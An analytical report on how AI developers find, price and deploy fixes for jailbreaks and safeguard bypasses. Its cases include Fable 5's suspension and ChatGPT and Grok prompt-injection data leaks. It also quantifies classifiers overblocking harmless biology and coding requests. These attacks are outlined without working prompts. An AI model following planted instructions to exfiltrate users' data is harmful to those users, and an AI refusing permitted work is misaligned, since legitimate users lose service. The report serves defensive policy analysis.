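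Actual notice has varied. Anthropic gave customers about six months' notice before it retired Claude 2 in July 2025, but only 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November 2026. It deprecated Mythos Preview in June 2026 and had not set a retirement date by late November. According to OpenAI's table, customers got three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the minimum for generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period.

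A developer that relies on normal model retirement to remove a weakness can wait more than a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in service for 14 months, and according to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. AWS promised to keep each model it added to Bedrock before September 2026 on the service for at least 12 months.

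Some customers ignore notices until something breaks. GitHub scheduled short outages on 16 and 23 July, when every request would return an error, before it closed its model-hosting service on 30 July (GitHub, 2026). A developer could use the same technique to find customers who still depend on a vulnerable version, without cutting them off permanently.

Providers can also move customers automatically. When Microsoft retired an early version of GPT-4o in its government cloud in March 2026, it switched standard customers to GPT-4.1 where a matching service existed. But customers who had reserved computing capacity had to switch by hand.

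A shutdown date may not apply to everyone, either. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* mentions private arrangements that can keep an older model available after its official end. It also describes an extended period of at least three months in which the provider may charge more. To know when the last copy has the fix, a developer has to account for these exceptions.

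### Fine-tuned copies

Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If the fine-tuned copy runs on the developer's servers, a new classifier can screen its traffic. But a fix to the original model's parameters does not carry over, because the copy now has its own, different parameters. The customer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result.

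OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned copies on the same schedule as the models they came from, so it can force customers off a vulnerable copy. However, it is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training there, although their existing copies will keep working until the original models retire. A customer who learns after that date that a copy has a weakness in its parameters will have no self-service way to make a corrected one, and will have to choose between the vulnerable copy and a standard model.

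In 2025 Anthropic said that some forms of access, such as fine-tuning, may make safeguards harder to enforce. It said the executive responsible for its scaling policy would review the safeguards before the company offered a significantly new form of such access.

### Private installations and devices

Some organisations run a model in their own data centre, sometimes without an internet connection, because they handle secrets or medical records. The developer can supply a new classifier or model, but the organisation's staff have to approve it, carry it in on a drive if there is no connection, and check that their other software still works. The developer may never learn whether they installed it. It could issue licences that expire unless the customer installs updates, but a hospital that depends on the model would have good reason to refuse those terms.

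An outsider who knows the jailbreak usually cannot reach an offline copy, so a slow update matters less there than on a public service. The remaining danger comes mainly from people inside the organisation, whose conversations the developer cannot monitor.

A fix is easier to send to phones and other devices, but harder to install on all of them. The maker of the app or operating system can offer the same update to millions of devices, but some will be switched off, short of storage or too old to receive it. A fix that changes the model's parameters may require a large download. The device may also have no classifier to update, since running a second model uses memory and battery power. If an app connects to a server, its maker can block it until the user updates it, but an app that works offline cannot check whether it is out of date. Models small enough for a phone are generally much less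 capable than those on servers, which limits the harm that a jailbreak can do.

### The share still exposed in an invented fleet

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier and begins releasing it on the staged schedule described above. The figures below are invented, and each deployment's percentages are shares of its own use. A quarter counts as 90 days.

| Deployment | Share of all use | Exposed after a day | Exposed after a week | Exposed after a quarter |
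|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloud resellers | 25% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Pinned versions on reserved servers | 10% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Offline installations | 5% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **Whole fleet** | **100%** | **70%** | **20%** | **3%** |

After a week, the developer's own service has been safe for days, but a fifth of all use is still exposed. Resellers account for half of that fifth and probably for most of the danger, because an attacker can open a reseller account in minutes. The developer would reduce the risk more by helping the slowest reseller than by trying to update the offline installations, even though those determine when the exposure ends.

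Suppose the fix is a new model instead of a classifier, and customers with pinned versions have six months to switch. If none of them has switched after a week and 40% have after a quarter, 25% of the whole fleet is still exposed after a week and 9% after a quarter. Changing only the row for pinned versions triples the share still exposed after a quarter.

### Open-weight models

No such table is possible for an open-weight model, because nobody knows how many copies exist. The parameters of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Anyone can copy them and run the model offline. A model of that size needs expensive hardware, but that probably won't stop a well-funded criminal group.

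The developer can publish a corrected version of the model or a new filter, and both help people who want a safer product. Someone who wants harmful answers can keep the old version, delete the filter or train the model to stop refusing, so they have little need for a jailbreak. Fixing a jailbreak therefore mainly protects services that companies build on the model, where users cannot change the safeguards.

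Companies that host open-weight models for others can also stop offering a version. Snowflake planned to drop two of OpenAI's open-weight models on the same day as Claude Opus 4. That would end access through Snowflake but not affect copies elsewhere.

Developers who are worried about misuse therefore have to act before publication. They can test for dangerous abilities, remove some material from the training data, or delay publication. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can also offer the model on its own servers first, where it can still repair or withdraw it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available on the company's services in October 2026 and that the parameters would follow by 4 November, which left the company less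 than two weeks to repair or withdraw the model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot also tried to make the model itself less useful to hackers. K3.1 Pro steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both from the training of the version it published, but kept general programming tasks.

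Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The table gives Moonshot's results, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

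| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

K3.1 Pro gained 57 percentage points over K3 when trained with the security material. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and Moonshot could not remove that without spoiling the product. Anyone with enough computing power can also train the published model on similar material.

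The 81% does not mean that the model can exploit four-fifths of real flaws. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave K3 a different set of 41 tasks, called ExploitBench, and it never ran code of its choice. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models succeeded on an average of 20 tasks. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably much easier.

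According to Maier, Moonshot does not want open-weight models to make AI better at hacking than it already is, and defends releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it considers the model weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this comparison because it is based on an in-house test.

In December, government testers published their own comparison. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so the result is compatible with Moonshot's claim to be behind the leaders. But in June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to only a few trusted partners. About five months later, anyone could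 download a model that performed similarly on these ranges, and no developer could repair or withdraw the downloaded copies.

### Hardening society instead

If nobody can repair a published model, society can still reduce the danger by protecting the targets people might use it to attack. Supporters of open release argue that open-weight models help with this. Moonshot, for example, says they let defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. It also says that powerful abilities should spread gradually.

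Defenders also get some warning, because the best open-weight models are behind closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. If defenders can use the closed models during those months, they can find and fix many of the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit.

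If patches still took an average of 52 days, as Huang and colleagues found in 2017, a four-month gap would leave only about ten weeks for finding a flaw beforehand and getting the patch onto every affected machine afterwards. AI may speed up finding the flaw and writing the patch, but a hospital still has to find time to restart its equipment, and some old devices cannot accept updates at all.

Hardening would offset the risk only if closed developers gave early access to many more defenders than a few trusted partners. Somebody would also have to pay the volunteers who maintain widely used software, and governments would have to keep measuring the gap so that defenders know how much time they have. Help would have to reach small organisations before attackers did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as calling the growing hacking ability of open-weight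 models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". These defences would therefore need funding for as long as the models remained useful to attackers.

Biological threats would be harder to defend against. DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can improve disease surveillance and stockpile protective equipment, but a few months' warning gives them little time to set this up. A new vaccine also has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to patients, whereas a software company can send out a patch within hours of finishing it.

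## What a repair costs

Developers can stop a bypass quickly by blocking a whole subject within hours or withdrawing the model within about a day. They often choose something slower because these measures are disruptive, mostly to people who did nothing wrong. The cost of a repair has five parts: finding the bypass, building the fix, running it, blocking harmless requests, and losing service while the model is restricted or withdrawn.

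### The five costs as a formula

total cost = F + B + (N × D × r) + (N × D × p × h) + (N × L × s)

- F is the cost of finding the bypass, including bounties, red-teamers' pay and the staff who read reports.
- B is the cost of building the fix, including staff time and the computing needed for training and testing.
- N is the number of requests a day, and D is the number of days the repaired safeguard stays in use.
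- r is the cost of the extra computing that the fix adds to each request.
- p is the rise in the share of requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks, and h is the average loss from each wrongly blocked request.
- L is the number of days of lost service, and s is the average loss from each request that the service would otherwise have answered. A restriction that turns away a tenth of requests for ten days counts as one day.

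The developer pays F and B once, while the other three terms grow with the number of requests. A developer with few users may therefore spend most of its money on engineers, while a popular service can lose far more through blocked requests. The formula leaves out the harm people do with the bypass when the repair is too slow.

### Finding the bypass

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find one could earn $520 an hour. At the current maximum of $35,000, the same work would pay $700 an hour.

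Only people who succeed earn that much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier bounty programme in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, which works out at about $20 an hour. The estimate is uncertain, but even its low end, 3,242 hours, gives only about $29 an hour. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid less for all this testing than it would for three of today's top bounties.

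That costs the developer little, but skilled people may decide that their chances of a reward are too low. For later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that worked on fewer questions. They also added 5% for each especially detailed answer. These changes give people more reason to finish a universal jailbreak instead of reporting a partial one.

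A bounty also has to compete with what a criminal would pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. In 2025 Anthropic planned to look for such sales and to consider raising its bounties if jailbreaks were worth more than it paid.

Bounties are only part of the cost of finding bypasses. Anthropic also hires threat intelligence companies, gives bounty participants free use of its models and has promised to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. It has not published what any of this costs.

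### Building the fix

Computing is a small part of the cost of an ordinary classifier update, since Anthropic could build and evaluate a new classifier in under three hours in its 2025 test. Staff time probably costs more. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams.

The company did not say how many people that was, so there is no way to work out what the doubling cost. The doubling also happened before a launch, not during a repair. Still, it shows that safeguards can take staff away from other work, and the delay to that work is a loss even if the company hires nobody.

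Redesigning a safeguard takes more people than retraining it. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues on Anthropic's latest classifier design has 29 authors, all at the company, though many probably worked on it only part of the time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the cost of retraining a main model to fix a jailbreak.

### Running it

A classifier that reads every request makes each one more expensive to serve. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, including the one Anthropic described in January 2026.

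| Design | Computing used by the classifiers (oldest design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new classifiers use 3.5% of the computing that the old ones used, not 3.5% of the main model's. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model, the new ones add about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the design adds about 1%.

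Most of the final saving in computing came from more efficient screening. In the third design, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger classifier. This screening took about 77% of the computing. The probe that replaced the small classifier uses almost no computing and passes on only about 5.5% of traffic, so nearly all the remaining computing is done by the larger classifier.

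The fall in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and it came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.073% on real traffic for a later version of the old design.

The latest design also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the increase from 0.036% to 0.050% would mean 1,400 more refused requests a day, some of them harmful. Anthropic measured the designs at different times, so a change in traffic could explain some of the difference. If the increase is real, Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for much lower computing costs and stronger protection.

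A developer can also use more computing to block fewer harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more harmful requests at the same false positive rate, so the developer could use a larger classifier and set its threshold higher.

### Harmless requests blocked

On a service with 10 million requests a day, a rise in false positives of 0.2 percentage points blocks 20,000 more harmless requests daily, or 1.8 million over 90 days. Developers do not publish estimates of the harm caused by each blocked request, which can range from a minute spent rephrasing a question to a business losing a customer because its software stopped working.

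Blocks are also unevenly distributed, which the average rate does not show. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this is not the share of requests blocked. Outside testers found much higher rates in some fields, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, recorded a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another company, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

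Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A customer who looked only at the overall index would not see how much the blocks affected scientists.

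On GPQA, answers from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, restored nearly 38 percentage points, so a student with a similar question would lose little by getting an answer from it instead of Fable 5. The loss may be larger on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, although the blocked tasks may have been harder.

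### Three repairs compared

Suppose a repair to the service with 10 million requests a day stays in use for 90 days and raises the false positive rate by 0.2 percentage points. The developer pays a $35,000 bounty. The other amounts are invented. Each harmless request that goes unanswered costs the user and the developer a combined 50 cents in lost time and income. A classifier update costs $20,000 to build, and retraining the main model costs $5 million. In the last column, the developer withdraws the model for ten days while engineers build the classifier update.

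| Cost | Small classifier update | Retraining the main model | Ten-day withdrawal and classifier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bypass | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Building the fix | $20,000 | **$5,000,000** | $20,000 |
| Running it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Harmless requests blocked | **$900,000** | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Service lost | $0 | $0 | **$50,000,000** |
| Total | $955,000 | $5,935,000 | $50,955,000 |

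Blocked requests make up 94% of the cost of the classifier update. Building makes up 84% of the cost of retraining, and lost service makes up 98% of the cost of the withdrawal. One day of withdrawal loses as many requests as 500 days of the extra blocking from the classifier update.

The result for the classifier update depends on how much false positives rise. An increase of 0.2 percentage points is large, because Anthropic's latest design flagged only 0.05% of traffic and would then flag five times as much. If the increase were below about 0.012 percentage points, finding the bypass and building the fix would cost more than the blocked requests.

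The loss per request affects the comparison less. If a weaker model answered in every case and reduced that loss from 50 cents to 5 cents, the total cost of the withdrawal would fall to about $5.1 million, but the same item would still be the largest cost in each column.

Running costs are zero here because the new classifier and the retrained model are the same size as the ones they replace. Running costs matter when a repair adds computing, as Anthropic's second design did. If serving each request costs one cent and the old classifiers add 23.7% to that, using 50% more computing for classification would add about $12,000 a day, more than the $10,000 a day lost through blocked requests. A developer could still use such a design to stop a serious jailbreak, but would have good reason to look for a cheaper one.

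### Narrowing Fable 5's biology block

Sometimes a safeguard needs repair because it blocks too much, as Fable 5's biology classifier did when the model launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of requests about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted this narrow block because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at practical science. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

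The broad block also caught people who wanted help understanding a blood test. Anthropic could not easily separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, because medical research and weapons research can look alike. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Raising the classifier's threshold would probably have let some dangerous requests through along with the harmless ones.

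Anthropic instead spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. The new rules describe the harmless uses in detail. In the company's checks, the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests and requests about research with both medical and military uses.

Anthropic installed the new classifier on its own main services on 6 August, 58 days after the launch, though the model had been offline for 19 of those days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A slow rollout therefore prolongs overblocking as well as exposure to a jailbreak.

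If 1,000 biology requests had gone to the weaker model each day, Anthropic's measured 85% reduction would leave about 150. The company did not publish the actual number of requests rerouted, the share of the remaining reroutes that are mistakes, or how many harmful requests each version of the safeguard misses. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguard still hinders legitimate users or whether the change made misuse easier.

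An earlier Anthropic project suggests that a safeguard can block less without weakening protection. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for public use. They then wrote more rules about harmless content, varied the training data and reset the thresholds. The improved version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the bounty programme. But participants had written those attacks to beat the prototype, so new attacks aimed at the improved version might have succeeded more often.

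Professional biologists gained less from the August change, because many of their requests still go to the weaker model. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, but they have to apply and prove who they are.

In September the company also reduced overblocking in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for this model because it was more capable of hacking, and said the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Better classifiers reduced the number of mistakes, but the models' growing ability offset part of the gain.

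### Who pays

| Cost | Who pays first | What developers have published | What they have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bypass | The developer, or the finder if there is no reward | Bounty ranges and one programme's total | Spending on staff, outside testers and threat intelligence |
| Building the fix | The developer | Hours to train and test one classifier | Staff numbers and the cost of retraining a main model |
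| Running it | The developer, which may raise prices | Computing overhead | The cost in money |
| Harmless requests blocked | Users | Some refusal rates | The loss per request |
| Service lost | Users and the developer | Dates of withdrawals | Lost income |

Billing rules can shift some of these costs between the developer and its customers. When Fable 5 launched, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model started to answer. Anthropic also gave a discount when the weaker model took over, charging a tenth of the standard input price for input it would otherwise have billed at 1.25 or 2 times that price (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

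Businesses that used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface had to set up the switch to the weaker model themselves. Without it, their software got a refusal when a classifier blocked a request. Bricken and colleagues warned customers to check every part of their software that sends requests, including retry buttons, because a blocked request would fail if it was sent without the setting.

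Anthropic later began charging customers for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears. As of September 2026, it charges for blocks by its classifiers for biology, for copying a model's abilities and for advanced AI development, but not for blocks by its cyber classifiers. The company says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the fewest false positives.

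Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked biology request of 5,000 tokens could cost a customer five cents, not counting any charge for the weaker model's answer. If all 20,000 extra false positives in the earlier example were like this, customers would pay $1,000 a day for requests that Fable 5 did not answer. This revenue slightly reduces the developer's financial incentive to correct overblocking, though it is too small to make overblocking profitable.

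Searching for bypasses also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. In September, according to Axios, Anthropic introduced protections for businesses that it considers equivalent to keeping no data.

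Who pays affects how quickly a developer acts. A company that has withdrawn a model loses income every day, so it has a strong reason to finish the repair and may accept a classifier that blocks too much. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one, so users bore the remaining cost. Users can also be better off with extra blocking than with a longer withdrawal. In the invented example, ten more days offline would cost $50 million, while 90 days of extra blocking would cost $900,000.

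Blocking harmless requests costs the developer little money until customers leave. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Customers notice these blocks, so competition gives developers a reason to correct a classifier's false positives.

Customers usually cannot see a jailbreak that still works, and the people it harms may not be customers. A developer that leaves it open avoids the cost of the repair, while the victims suffer the harm caused by the delay. Liability could make the developer pay for some of that harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. Such a limit would weaken the financial reason to repair a dangerous jailbreak before anyone uses it. OpenAI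 later retreated after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

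## How long repairs have taken in deployed systems

To work out how long a repair took, an outsider needs to know when the developer learned of the bypass and when a fix started running on its main service. Few published accounts give both dates. The most complete record covers Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline three days after releasing it in June 2026, but even in that case it is uncertain when Anthropic learned of the bypass.

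### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, to use in defending computer systems. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one.

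| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the public use the bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Yes, once someone found it |
| 9 to 12 June | US officials learn of Amazon's report | Yes |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone | No |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations | No, because Fable 5 is still offline |
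| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic announces a new classifier | No |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services | Rarely, since the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |

The export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

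Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defence. The first organisations to get it back were those that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Those among them that had used it before the order lost access for two weeks. The security expert Kate Moussouris argued that the controls harmed American cyber defence, in an article highlighted by Willison (2026).

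### The dispute over severity

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was and how fast the company should have acted. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued its order after Anthropic neither immediately repaired the safeguard nor took the model offline. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence.

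Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order came. In 2025 Anthropic had estimated that adjusting a classifier would often take one to ten days, so officials were expecting a repair near the fast end of that range, even though Anthropic said it had only a verbal description to work from. Officials had a stronger case for an interim measure, because Anthropic was already sending nearly all biology requests to a weaker model and could probably have done the same with cybersecurity requests within hours while it examined the report.

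The published evidence on severity favours Anthropic. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. Anthropic also tested whether eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the single exploit, and all of them could. An attacker who used the bypass only as Amazon's researchers had would therefore have gained nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

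Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined person might have obtained more with the same technique. The company says the technique gave access to only one borderline behaviour, inside the safety margin. It also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the department's own testers rated them much higher than the order implied. But Anthropic chose the models it compared and is also the source for CAISI's opinion.

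CNAS wrote on 26 June, four days before Anthropic published its comparison, that the severity was still contested. The officials who issued the order may therefore not have had Anthropic's results. They had to decide whether to restrict a model based on a trusted company's claims, when the developer and the government had no agreed way to grade the report.

### How long the Fable 5 repair took

The suspension lasted 19 days, but building the fix took less time than that. In its account of the episode, Anthropic says that it "moved quickly" but does not say when it began or finished training the new classifier. The published dates are consistent with a build time of anywhere from a few hours to about two and a half weeks.

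The shorter end of that range is plausible, because Anthropic built and evaluated a classifier in under three hours in its 2025 test. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said it had spent the previous two weeks reviewing the report and evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Government researchers also had to test the new safeguards, and the Commerce Department had to decide to lift the controls. Some of this work probably happened during the training, so it is unclear from the account which step delayed the return.

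Time to patch includes all of these steps. If Anthropic first heard of the bypass between the release and the order, its time to patch was 19 to 22 days. The exposure window on the public service was at most about three days, because nobody could use the bypass while the model was offline. This repair would therefore look slow in a ranking of developers by time to patch but fast in a ranking by exposure.

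The repair also covered only one technique. CNAS mentions several companies besides Amazon, and 0DIN said it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in the same minor category as Amazon's, but described a repair only for Amazon's.

### Repairs after government tests

Government testers have produced some of the most precise figures on jailbreaks, but most describe the attack rather than the repair. CNAS reports how long AISI took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, but not how long either developer took to respond.

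It is also unclear whether AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 still worked on launch day. Knowing that would require the date of a fix or the result of a retest. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model, so either it did not regard AISI's jailbreak as universal or it did not count a jailbreak found in testing before release.

In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that the US government's CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used them to control systems the agent could access and to impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

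This is one of the fastest repairs on record for a deployed AI system, but it is a poor guide to how long jailbreaks take to fix. CAISI had found faults in the software around the model, which engineers could correct without collecting examples or retraining a classifier. A repair that takes one business day can also give an attacker three days, if the report arrives on Friday afternoon and the fix is ready on Monday afternoon.

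### Two leaks in ChatGPT

Two more of the dated repairs fixed software faults that put users' data at risk. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found both faults. The safeguards that failed were meant to keep conversations private, whereas those discussed so far stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer still has to receive a report, build a fix and install it, so the same two dates matter.

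Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) publicly disclosed the earlier flaw on 30 March 2026. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send a user's messages and uploaded files to an attacker without the user's knowledge. OpenAI had fully deployed a fix on 20 February, 38 days before the disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

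OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). The time to patch therefore started before Check Point's report, on a date OpenAI did not give, and counting from the report would understate it. If Check Point had not also found the flaw, OpenAI might have fixed it without telling the public.

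The later flaw let attackers get around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. The setting restricts features that connect ChatGPT to the web, leaving attackers fewer ways to get data out of a conversation. On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point that it had fixed the flaw. Check Point then retested its technique and confirmed that it no longer worked (Duggan, 2026, *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*).

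This fix is better supported than most because Check Point retested it, so the person who declared it finished was not the only one to test it. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Users had nothing to install, and the rollout should have been almost immediate.

Neither Duggan nor The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) gives the date on which Check Point told OpenAI about the bypass, so the start of the repair is unknown. Business customers were exposed for at most 217 days before the fix, since OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for them on 13 February. Personal accounts began to get it on 4 June and were exposed for at most 106 days.

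The actual exposure may have been much shorter. Duggan points out that Check Point does not say when OpenAI introduced the faulty settings. Check Point also described no case of misuse. It published its findings on 5 November, 48 days after the fix. A week earlier, another company had described a different flaw in the same part of ChatGPT. That flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two vulnerabilities were separate, so fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

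### A report without a fix date

Some accounts give the date a bypass was found but not the date it was fixed. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way around the safeguards that stop ChatGPT from making sexualised images of people, including real ones. Mindgard, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, found the bypass on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. Its timeline has no date for a fix.

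Mindgard reported the bypass to OpenAI 27 days after finding it and published the finding 22 days later. Even if OpenAI had repaired the bypass on the day of the report, anyone else who had found it in early January would have had almost four weeks to use it.

### The Grok leak and the change in Gemini

xAI's handling of a flaw in its chatbot Grok is the clearest case of a slow response. Someone who asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page could unknowingly send the attacker their name, approximate location and chat history. The security company Adversa AI found the flaw. According to its own timeline in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), it told xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty, and tried to reach xAI again on 4 and 10 August. It reproduced the leak on 19 August and published the next day.

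The flaw still worked 77 days after the report, when Adversa AI's timeline ends, so the time to patch is at least 77 days. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no schedule for a fix. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) says that xAI did not respond, but this seems to apply only to the August messages.

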